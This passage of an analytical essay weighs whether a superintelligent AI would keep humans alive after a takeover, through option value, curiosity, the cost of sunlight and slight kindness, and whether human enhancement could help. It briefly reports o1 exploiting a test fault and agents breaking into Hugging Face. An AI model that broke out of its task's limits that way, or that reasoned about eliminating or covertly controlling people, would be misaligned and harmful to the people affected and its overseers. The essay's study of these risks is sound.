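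His most plausible example is a young AI that sells people treatments for ageing and gets "whatever it wants" in return. Humans would be useful to the AI because they still controlled things it needed, but they would become less useful with every sale.

### Keeping humans in case they are needed

Turchin and the 2023 letter both argue that an AI should keep humans while it is unsure whether it will need them, because it could still kill them later but might be unable to bring them back. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

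Suppose that the AI gives up c by keeping humans, that the chance of its later needing them is q, and that it would then have to spend K to recreate them. If the need would be worth at least K, it should keep them when

qK > c

If c = 1, q = 1% and K = 1,000, the left-hand side is 10, so the superior intelligence keeps humans. Even a small chance that humans will be useful is enough if they are hard enough to recreate.

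The reader who played the indifferent AI partly accepted this. In that role, the reader said the AI would probably keep humans in some form because they take so few resources. But its highest priority would be working out the best strategy, after which it would know whether humans were any use. It warned humans not to expect its uncertainty "to save you for long". If q halved every year in the example above, qK would fall below c in the fourth year. If the AI learned very fast, that might happen within days.

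The letter offers a partial answer, that an AI could also be uncertain about its own goals. Training might have given it aims that it doesn't fully understand, or it might have hidden some of them from itself so that enemies couldn't exploit them. If so, it might discover that it had wanted humans alive all along, but it might equally discover that it had wanted them dead. Doubt about its goals could last longer than doubt about strategy, though a superintelligence would presumably be good at examining itself.

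Good records weaken the argument further because they lower K. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold all the information about humans. He asks any AI that must kill people to freeze their brains, or at least to scan them and keep the scans almost for ever. The letter includes a similar request that the AI first make sure it could bring humanity back. But if stored scans reduced K from 1,000 to 50, qK would be 0.5 and the AI would do better to keep the scans and kill the people. The AI would lose very little of its option, and people would have to hope that it someday exercised that option.

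Turchin calculates from known masses that keeping everyone alive would take only about a hundred-billionth of the easily available matter. He also thinks it safe to say that humans have at least 1% of the usefulness of all the resources available to any future AI, but this is a guess about uses that nobody has identified. If it were right, humans would be worth keeping, because their share of the usefulness would be about a billion times the share of matter they needed.

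### Whether humans would be interesting

In a 2023 television interview, Elon Musk said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He founded the AI company xAI the same year with the stated aim of understanding the universe. Turchin gives a more specific reason for an AI to be curious about humans. It might want to simulate human history to estimate how often minds like itself arise, and so what kinds of alien AI it might meet. Destroying humans early on would make this harder.

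Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a web page accompanying their book. They doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in the human sense, since it could investigate the world without feeling curious. Even if it did value interesting things, it could use the matter and energy that sustain humans to make something it found more interesting. Humans are certainly more interesting than most of the solar system, but to be kept for that reason they would have to be more interesting than the other minds an AI could build to study.

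An AI also wouldn't need to keep many people to learn about them. A pollster can estimate the share of people who hold an opinion to within about one percentage point by asking 10,000 people at random. Asking the other eight billion would add almost nothing. An AI that kept only a sample of that size would still kill almost all of humanity. Turchin answers that every person holds a lot of unique information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct, but he adds that an AI could preserve it with few resources by uploading people, or copying their minds into a computer. This would again protect the information better than the people.

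Being interesting to an AI could also be unpleasant for humans. Scientists learn how something works partly by interfering with it, and an AI that wanted to understand human grief would have a reason to cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible.

### Whether an AI would conserve humans

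People protect many species that have little practical use to them, so an AI might protect humans for similar reasons. Turchin quotes a Reddit user who suggested that humans might live as wildlife, which an AI would mostly leave alone but sometimes cull, or as livestock, working animals or pets.

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people protect nature selectively. People campaign for pandas, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many would be glad if the mosquitoes that carry malaria died out too, since the disease kills about half a million children a year. An AI with some urge to conserve might likewise keep only the parts of nature that appealed to it, and humans might not be among them.

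An AI that kept humans might also change them to suit itself. The larvae of screwworm flies eat the flesh of living animals. People with enough skill in genetics might keep the flies but change them so that the larvae did less harm, or at least numbed their victims. An AI could find some human states of mind just as objectionable, and might breed humans who didn't feel lonely or make music. If it valued humans only as historical relics, it might keep their brains "in amber" or store a description of their atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider any of these outcomes happy, although some would leave humans alive.

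One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people have set aside only occasional fragments of low-value land as national parks. Another replied that the Earth probably makes up no larger a share of the planets' mass than national parks do of the Earth's land. That seems right, since the Earth's share is about 0.2%, while national parks cover about 2% of the United States. The comparison is less encouraging if we consider economic value, because parks tend to be on land that nobody badly wanted, while the Earth's rock and metal may be easier to build with than the gas of Jupiter, which has most of the planets' mass.

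### The price of a little sunlight

All these arguments depend on how much an AI would give up by keeping humans. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, it could leave a gap through which sunlight would still reach the Earth. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, whose radius is r, blocks a disc of area πr². Its share of the light is therefore

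πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

The AI could keep people alive in other ways, some of which would take far fewer resources than others. Turchin allows ten tonnes of material per person in space, compared with about fifty by his figures on the International Space Station. Stations for everyone would then weigh about 100 billion tonnes. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion bodies at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output of roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

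| What the AI would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|
| Leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| House everyone in space stations | about 10⁻¹¹ of the easily available solid matter |
| Supply only the energy that human bodies use | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Leave the Earth itself unmined | about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system |

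The last row also comes from Turchin, and it weakens the hope that humans could be left alone on Earth. A gap in the collectors would not help them if the AI took the planet apart to build the collectors. Turchin suggests that asteroids would be easier to mine because the Earth's gravity makes it hard to lift material, but he concedes that the planet is doomed if an AI is in a hurry to collect all of the Sun's energy. Moving everyone into space stations would use tens of billions of times less matter than sparing the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep humans using as little matter as possible might well prefer the stations.

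The AI may want the Sun's mass more than its light. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, observes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the theoretical limits on computing depend on energy, most of which is in the form of mass. An AI might therefore take the Sun apart, leaving no sunlight to let through to the Earth. It could still light the Earth artificially by fusing about nine million tonnes of hydrogen a year, which over a billion years would use up about four trillionths of the Sun. This is a smaller share than the gap in the collectors, but the AI would have to build and run a very large light source for people instead of leaving them alone.

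### How little an AI would have to care

Paul Christiano argues that because keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources, the AI would need to care about them only very slightly to do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend far more than that on aims such as avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano estimates that humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind. Carl Shulman agrees almost entirely.

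Whether humans survive could depend on the exact fraction of its resources that an AI gave them. If it controlled only this solar system, a trillionth of the Sun's output could power every human body several hundred times over, but that is only about 1/450 of what the AI would have to give up to leave the Earth its sunlight. A millionth would be ample for either purpose. A trillionth of the AI's energy would also be enough for the sunlight once it controlled more than about 450 stars like the Sun, but people would have to survive until then. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly argues that an AI could care about you a little but not enough to keep you alive. It might be willing to pay $1 for your survival, but if it was dismantling the planet, your air and food would have to be manufactured and would cost more than that, so it would let you die.

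Soares objects instead that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care fully. Even an AI that cared about what weak creatures want could interpret that in many ways. It could grant people's wishes exactly as stated, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive the results. It could give babies what they want now and never let them grow up. Or it could build something that resembled humans but suited its own taste better, much as people who cared about wild animals might redesign them to suffer less.

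He also doubts that humans are as kind as Christiano thinks. If he could satisfy every fish's preferences for $5, he might do it, but not if he could instead spend the $5 on helping the fish to develop minds and learn about friendship. Even a tiny amount of money goes to the best available use, and giving a weak creature what it wants may be only close to the best. This is a good objection to the claim that people care about weaker creatures on those creatures' own terms, but a weaker reason to expect humans to die, because fish that learned about friendship would still have survived.

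Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how likely a machine is to develop kindness. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that helped to make people kind, such as their need to trade favours and their habit of understanding others through empathy. He concludes that a machine with a different history is very unlikely to end up the same. Christiano argues that if ten separate accidents each made humans kinder, kindness must develop fairly easily, and machines will have accidents of their own. For example, developers train AI systems to imitate people and to behave in ways that people like.

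Christiano finds one argument for the difference between humans and AI compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while humans were not very clever, but developers go on training an AI as it becomes clever enough to see when kindness doesn't benefit it. He thinks this would remove a slight kindness only if kindness were a real disadvantage in training. Neither he nor Soares can test much of this on a superior intelligence. Today's language models often sound caring, but Soares doesn't think this is much evidence that they care.

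A tiny preference that an AI acquires by accident could also be an unpleasant one. One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of a wish to protect weak creatures shouldn't also have a trillionth of a wish to watch its enemies suffer, or to exercise power over others. Christiano's argument doesn't exclude this. He says himself that when so few resources are at stake, a tiny preference for humans to live or die would decide the outcome.

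### Why a low price is not a reason to pay

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77 from the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output, and $77 is about the same fraction of Arnault's fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to, and his wealth has very little to do with that. If he gave $77 at a time to random causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that.

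Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, their survival wouldn't depend on the solar system being large, because a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth would be enough to power every human body.

Yudkowsky doubts that humans could count on an easygoing AI that took a few gigawatts and then stopped, because he thinks developers would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. As evidence, he cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model kept trying and found another fault that let it start the program itself and have it output the answer. In a later and much stronger example of the same persistence, agents with impossible tasks broke into another company, Hugging Face. Even a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its work.

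Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One said he has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. The usual reply is that he gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that you are not one of them. An earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates as the example and made this point explicitly.

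Another reader proposed a fairer comparison. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over by force and grew it until it made $170 billion. You then ask him for a $77 pension so that you won't starve. Most people would expect the real Arnault to agree, because unlike a stranger, you already had the money and he owes his business to you. But the same reader accepted that a superintelligence might not share Arnault's sense of fairness.

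Humans stand out from the countless other things an AI could spend its resources on. They already exist, so it has to do something about them, even if only by neglect, whereas it never has to consider most possible causes. They also built it. In one sceptical reply, an imagined "GPT-100" explains that humans are just one of its many predecessors, and that if it gave them an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too. This is a fair point about how little a mind might feel it owed to its distant ancestors. But such claims would use a serious share of the AI's resources only if there were a great many of them. A thousand claims, each as large as the sunlight that reaches Earth, would take less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

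Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Yudkowsky shows that an AI with no interest in humans wouldn't keep them just because doing so would take few of its resources, and Christiano agrees that such an AI might kill them. But Christiano claims that an AI would probably have some slight interest in humans, a possibility the essay on sunlight hardly discusses, as several of its readers complained. Yudkowsky seems clearly right about an AI with no interest in humans, but nobody has good evidence on whether an AI would have some. An estimate near even, such as Christiano's guess of a 50% chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover, may be as much as anyone can justify.

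Some later estimates put the risk of extinction a little lower. Another reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people if they took over with bad aims. The reader later lowered this to perhaps 20%, because of possible bargains with other minds and the likelihood that AIs would be slightly kind. Redwood Research, which also thinks extinction is unlikely, says moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't much change what people do.

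### What people could do to be worth more

People can't do much to change the sunlight calculation, the difficulty of recreating their species or the fact that they built the first AIs. If those considerations protect humans, they will do so however people behave. The same is largely true of a superintelligence's curiosity about its own origins.

People could make themselves more useful as workers by developing abilities that machines lack, which might help until machines acquired them. They could also preserve many languages and ways of life. An AI interested in humans would then learn less from a small sample and have a reason to keep more people. The most obvious precaution, a complete archive of human culture and biology with brain scans, would improve the chance that something could bring humans back. But it might also do harm, because it would make an AI less dependent on living people.

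Whether an AI cares slightly about humans depends mostly on how its developers train it, and partly on luck. Other people's good behaviour would matter only if the AI learned from it or wanted to reciprocate. Property rights are easier to influence, because legislatures could establish them before any AI was strong enough to ignore them.

Having a little value to an AI also protects people only if they pose almost no danger to it. Suppose an AI values human survival at a billionth of everything it has, which is more than twice what the Earth's sunlight is worth to it, and could kill everyone without effort. If it also saw a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would make it lose everything, that risk alone would cancel out the value of keeping them.

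Christiano pointed out that a powerful AI could easily guard people instead of killing them. A weak AI would need either a much stronger reason to keep people alive or much better evidence that they were harmless, because it couldn't guard them easily.

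## Human self-improvement as a means of survival

The arguments about trade and sunlight were mostly based on current human abilities, which enhancement would change. Some supporters of enhancement want people to keep pace with machines, so that no superior intelligence gets far ahead. Others want people to become better partners for AI, or less dangerous to everyone. These aims can conflict, because greater intelligence makes people more dangerous as enemies as well as more useful as allies.

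### Keeping pace by merging with machines

People might keep up with machines by making the machines part of themselves, which *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls intelligence amplification. Vinge thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also expected amplification to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building an AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems.

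Elon Musk argues for merging with AI mainly because people communicate much more slowly than computers. Dezeen reported his estimate that computers exchange a trillion bits per second, while people who speak or type manage about 10. He suggested that a fast connection between brains and computers might produce a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and might even solve the problem of controlling AI. In a talk that Verdict covered, he said that people would be "left behind" even if AI were benign, but that with such a connection they could "go along for the ride".

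OpenAI's Sam Altman made a different argument in a 2017 blog post. According to The Nation (2026), he saw two possible futures, in which humans either start digital intelligence and then fade away or merge with it. The Debrief quotes him calling a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about each other.

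But belonging to one species hasn't stopped humans from fighting each other. A merge is unlikely to include everyone at once, and anyone left out would still face a superior intelligence. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* adds that a superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so for both to be on a single team, as Altman wants, humans would have to become digital beings. Many people who would welcome a faster way to use a computer would not agree to become one.

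### What brain implants can do

Brain-computer interfaces translate brain activity into commands for a machine. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes their medical uses as a stepping stone for Musk towards symbiosis with AI. So far, nearly all the progress has been medical. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Musk's company Neuralink on 28 January 2024. Exactly two years later, Reuters reported that the company had 21 participants in its trials. Teslarati's *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip* reports that a former police sergeant from Vancouver became the 26th recipient in May 2026.

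Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that Musk had predicted about a thousand brain implant recipients by 2026. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) put the worldwide total across all companies' trials at only about a hundred people in October 2026.

Brain implants work well for the people who need them. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used an implant to speak every day for two years. Another device let a paralysed person type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink says some of its users have reached 40 words a minute by imagining that each of their ten fingers is a letter.

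In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor by thought. It said this beat most able-bodied people, but ETV Bharat notes that nobody has independently checked the claim. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, thinks it matters more whether the implant can work every day without constant adjustment. Neuralink reports that some users now recalibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

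An implant that matches a computer mouse restores an ability most people already have, but it doesn't help anyone keep pace with a superintelligence. By Musk's figures, its data rate would have to double about 36 more times to reach a trillion bits per second.

Other hardware may be faster. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's brain implant, compared with about 40 for speech. But the company got this result by decoding sheep's responses to sounds, which is quite different from a person expressing thoughts at that speed.

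The limit may also be in the brain rather than the connection. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared how fast people type, play video games and solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. They found that people do nearly everything at around 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion bits per second. They expect that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same slow rate, and suggest that a telephone would be fast enough.

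Supporters of merging could answer that they want to add new machinery for thinking to the brain, not just a faster connection. Vinge thought this would be vastly harder than improving the connection. He wrote that a grid of receivers in an adult brain "certainly won't do it", but that it might work if the grid were present while the brain was forming in the embryo. This method would come too late for everyone now alive.

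Investors are still interested in brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that it was backing Merge Labs, which Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity and which hopes to connect with the brain at much higher bandwidth. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) gives two reported figures for the round, $250 million and $252 million. A rival with similar roots, Bridge Neurotech, plans a wearable device that uses ultrasound to track blood flow in the brain. Its founder says people don't really want brain surgery, according to Infobae, so a wearable device could make interfaces far more common. However, blood flow takes a second or more to respond to brain activity, so measuring it doesn't look promising as a way to think at machine speed.

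### Smarter children

Genetic enhancement would avoid brain surgery, but it would have to wait for children to grow up. The standard early estimates come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would test several embryos and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. The average gain in IQ points is

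gain = i × 7.5 × r

where i is how far the best of n embryos usually lies above the average, in standard deviations, and 7.5 is Shulman and Bostrom's assumption about how much the genetic part of IQ varies between one couple's embryos. The remaining term, r, is the correlation between the prediction and the true genetic value. They worked out the greatest possible gains, for which r is 1. The last column shows what happens if r is 0.5.

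| Embryos to choose from | i | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.2 |

Shulman and Bostrom also considered turning stem cells from the chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, then using them to make more embryos. Repeating this would fit several generations of selection into a few years. They estimated the maximum gain from ten such generations at somewhat under 130 IQ points. No laboratory has yet turned stem cells into human eggs capable of producing a baby.

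Real predictions were poor at first. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would gain only about 2.5 IQ points. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was promising more than six points from a choice of ten embryos, which implies an r slightly above 0.5. By August 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, two other companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were openly selling embryo IQ predictions for about $6,000 to $50,000. Parents will not know for years whether their children are as clever as the companies predicted.

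The effect on the whole population would be tiny, because IVF accounts for only a few per cent of births even in the United States. If 3% of newborns gained six points each, their generation's average would rise by less than a fifth of a point.

A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would turn 20 in 2047. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the length would double 60 times in 20 years. Starting from 16 hours, the most that METR thinks its present tasks can measure reliably, it would reach more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

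That absurd answer mainly shows that nobody should extend the trend so far. A system that can finish tasks twice as long also isn't twice as intelligent, because task length doesn't measure intelligence. But AI progress could slow enormously and still leave the child behind. If task length doubled only every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold by 2047, to roughly eight years of full-time work. Embryo selection would have added perhaps six IQ points in the same period. So selection can't keep people level with AI unless AI nearly stops improving, although the comparison doesn't show how dangerous an AI that could finish such long tasks would be.

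### Better partners for AI

In December 2025, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster proposed in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that humans and AI should improve each other. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of AI that improves itself without them. Developers would train and test systems for collaboration at every stage of research, from choosing a problem and designing experiments to finding out what went wrong. Weston and Foerster hope the result will be "co-superintelligence", in which AI also raises human abilities far above their present level.

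They expect this to be faster than self-improvement, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could redirect the research at each step. A joint team might find ways to prove that an AI system was safe. This is a sensible plan for the next few years. As long as people have something to add, it raises V, the value of human survival to the AI, in the inequality V + E > R + pL.

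Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions" and eventually surpass them by a large margin at everything measurable. They also expect a successful collaboration to produce a system that can improve itself. Yet they want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. Once an AI is better at every step, people will be necessary only if a rule requires them, and a company that ignored the rule would probably work faster.

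People would also get most of their new ability from the AI. A scientist who does brilliant work with an AI assistant would lose much of that ability if the assistant stopped helping, so the scientist's skill would give them little bargaining power.

In slides for a talk, Zeng, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, raises a more basic difficulty. He observes that an AI able to evolve can adapt more easily than people can, because human evolution is much slower, "especially at the mind level". Aligning AI with human values is hard, but he thinks aligning humans with the future will be harder. He wants beneficial humans as well as beneficial AI. (Post-singularity symbiosis, the research programme that takes loss of control as given, also includes strengthening humans.)

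Zeng is surely right about genes. Culture changes faster than genes do, as the spread of laws against slavery in the nineteenth century shows, but those laws still took decades of argument and at least one major war. If a good partnership needs both sides to adapt, the AI may have to wait a long time for humans, and would need some other reason to do so.

### Making people less dangerous

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to change people's motives as well as their abilities. They first argued for this in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), and at greater length in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They had terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and climate change in mind rather than AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

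1. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future.
2. It is easier to do great harm than great good, and technology keeps increasing the harm that a few people can do.
3. Cognitive enhancement would speed up technology, and so put that power into more hands.
4. Moral education works too slowly to keep up.
5. Altruism and a sense of fairness have a partly biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might be able to strengthen them.

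They conclude that research on moral enhancement is urgent, and that making people cleverer without making them morally better could be disastrous. If they are right, moral enhancement could reduce the threat motive by lowering p, the chance that humans harm a superior intelligence.

Experiments have given the fifth premise little support. The hormone oxytocin was an early hope because it seemed to make people more trusting. But when De Dreu and colleagues gave it to Dutch men in 2011, the men favoured other Dutch people over Germans and Arabs more strongly than men who had taken a placebo. A larger experiment by Declerck and colleagues in 2020 failed to find the original effect on trust. Antidepressants that raise serotonin can make people less willing to harm one person to save several others. Whether this is a moral improvement depends on whether it is wrong to harm one person to save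 several, which philosophers have argued about for centuries.

John Harris, another philosopher, objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that being good is worth little in a person who isn't free to be bad. He would rather help people reason better. Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are kind by temperament don't seem less free than others. They also imagined a "God Machine" that leaves people alone until they are about to do something terrible, such as commit murder, and then changes their minds without their noticing. They accepted that this would take away some freedom but thought it could be worth it. A superintelligence might agree, and might use such a machine to make people harmless, with or without their consent, rather than kill them.

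Nearly everyone would have to undergo moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu recognised in 2008 that the people who most need it would be the least likely to want it, and suggested making it compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water supply. That would require unenhanced politicians to decide what counts as good character and impose it on everyone else. Parker Crutchfield argued in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019) that a compulsory programme should also be secret, but secretly drugging people would be questionable evidence of humanity's good character to an AI.

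Moral enhancement might achieve very little if only some groups accepted it. In the earlier example, 1,000 groups each had a 0.1% chance per year of attacking, and the chance of at least one attack was about 63%. If moral enhancement made 900 of the groups completely safe, the chance of an attack would fall to about 10%. But if the 100 groups that refused had posed nearly all the danger, it would stay close to 63%.

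Moral enhancement may be easier to verify than a promise, because an AI might be able to check whether someone had a particular gene or had taken a drug, but can't easily tell whether a promise is sincere. A change that people could not easily undo would also be a more credible commitment than a policy that the next government could cancel. Both advantages depend on a treatment that reliably makes people peaceful, which nobody has.

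### The human part of a merged mind

Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, to learn how the two could play better together than either alone. The former world champion Garry Kasparov played an early match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Having a human on the team helped for perhaps a decade, but programs are now so strong that a human partner contributes little in an ordinary game.

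Something similar could happen inside a merged mind. Suppose its human part has to do a tenth of the steps in any piece of work at ordinary human speed, while its machine part does the rest 1,000 times faster. The work then takes 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or about a tenth, of the time an unaided person would need, so the merged mind is about ten times as fast as a person. If the machine can also do the human's steps, it would be 1,000 times as fast as a person on its own, and keeping the human slows it down by a factor of about 100. Merged people who competed with one another, or with pure AIs, would be under pressure to hand more and more of the steps to their machine parts.

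Someone who had handed over all of them would be a passenger, perhaps more so than Musk meant when he talked about going along for the ride, and would survive only if the machine wanted to keep them alive. People would still need the machine to care about them, just as they would if they had never merged, and they would also have given it direct access to their brains. Merging with an AI that already had good values might be pleasant, but if nobody had chosen the AI's goals, merging could make it easier for the AI to manipulate people.

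Even a successful merge might not preserve what people wanted to save. Vinge argues that a mind can't live forever without growing, because after a few thousand years it would start to repeat itself. He asks what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with "the soul that it was originally". He also expects minds to share memories and parts of themselves over fast connections, until it is hard to tell where one ends and another begins.

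A defender of merging can answer that people already go through something like this. An adult has little in common with the four-year-old they used to be, and nobody thinks the child has died. Vinge hopes that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. This answer may satisfy people who mainly want their own lives to continue, but it would not satisfy those who want humans, with human bodies and families, to still exist in a thousand years.

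### Strength and danger grow together

The aims of enhancement conflict most clearly in the inequality. Suppose enhancement makes people s times as capable, and that V, E and L all grow in proportion, where L is what the superior intelligence loses if humans harm it. It then does better to spare them when

s(V + E − pL) > R

If V + E is greater than pL, becoming more capable helps humans, and enough capability will outweigh R, the value of the resources they use. If V + E is smaller than pL, the left-hand side is negative, and every increase in capability makes their position worse. The following cases use the original example's invented numbers, V = 1, E = 2, R = 4 and L = 50.

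| Case | V + E | R + pL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as they are, p = 0.1 | 3 | 9 | elimination |
| Three times as capable, p = 0.1 | 9 | 19 | elimination |
| Humans as they are, p = 0.02 | 3 | 5 | elimination |
| Three times as capable, p = 0.02 | 9 | 7 | survival |

Strength therefore helps people only if the intelligence already has good reason to trust them. This supports Persson and Savulescu's view that moral enhancement should come before other enhancements, or at least alongside them. The opposite is happening in the market, where parents can buy predictions of an embryo's IQ but not of how kind the child will be.

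The equal growth of V, E and L is only an assumption. People might become much more useful without becoming much more dangerous, for example by improving at art and medicine but not at building weapons or rival AIs. But most kinds of general intelligence would help with both. If the superior intelligence were so far ahead that even enhanced humans could neither help nor hurt it, V, E and L would all stay close to zero and enhancement would hardly matter, just as a promise of harmlessness from the very weak hardly matters.

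Enhancement is also slow and hard to hide. An AI that noticed a programme to breed cleverer humans would have about 20 years' warning before they became stronger, and might have a reason to attack before then. The programme might also raise p, because people who think they can win a war are more likely to start one.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he decided he couldn't say that it was. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

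Enhanced humans who greatly outperformed everyone else would themselves be a superior intelligence to anyone outside that elite. They would start out rich, since a set of embryo tests costs $50,000, and they would share the human desire for status and the human record of treating weaker peoples badly. They might also think they had passed a threshold of moral status that ordinary people had not. Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors, and that their "knowledge of our roots" would soften any injustice. An artificial mind would lack those roots, but might also lack the old rivalries. Neither shared roots nor a lack of rivalry is reassuring enough to rely on.

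### Getting stronger before a superior intelligence exists

Enhancement makes more sense as a way for people to become wiser before a superior intelligence arrives than as a way to keep pace with one. More capable people might work out how to give an AI humane values, or realise sooner that they should wait before building one. Yudkowsky and Soares have favoured a similar plan, in which governments halt the development of superintelligence while scientists make humans more intelligent.

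Small average gains could matter more for this purpose than for keeping pace, because they greatly increase the number of people with very rare abilities. Among 100,000 ordinary children, about 135 would have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by six points without changing the spread, about 470 would. A few hundred more people of that ability could make a real difference to a small research field, if a shortage of such people is holding the field back and enough of them wanted to work in it.

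They would be starting their careers around 2050, so the plan needs slow progress in AI or a pause of two decades or more. AI companies and governments have found it hard to promise even a short slowdown. But a pause with a purpose and a rough end date may be easier to agree to than a permanent ban, because nobody would have to give up superintelligence for good.

People with enhanced intelligence could also build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose that at the present rate a superintelligence is 20 years away, and that researchers need 30 years to learn how to make one safe. If enhancement doubled the speed of both AI development and safety research, superintelligence would take 10 years and safety 15, which would still be too late. If it doubled the speed of safety research but made AI development only a quarter faster, safety would take 15 years and superintelligence 16. Enhancement would therefore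 have to speed up safety research more than AI development. Moral enhancement might help by making talented people more willing to work on safety, and so might laws or better pay.

Co-improvement would take much less time than genetic selection, because a researcher can start using a better AI tool the same day. Weston and Foerster say that research on collaboration should begin now rather than after systems are fully deployed. But co-improvement requires people to trust the tools, and that trust will be least certain when the tools are most powerful.

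Enhancing humans before a superintelligence exists would also partly avoid the conflict between strength and harmlessness, because humans could become stronger while there was no superintelligence to launch a preventive attack. They would still have to deal with one another's fears. A country might worry about its future if a rival were raising a generation of unusually intelligent children.
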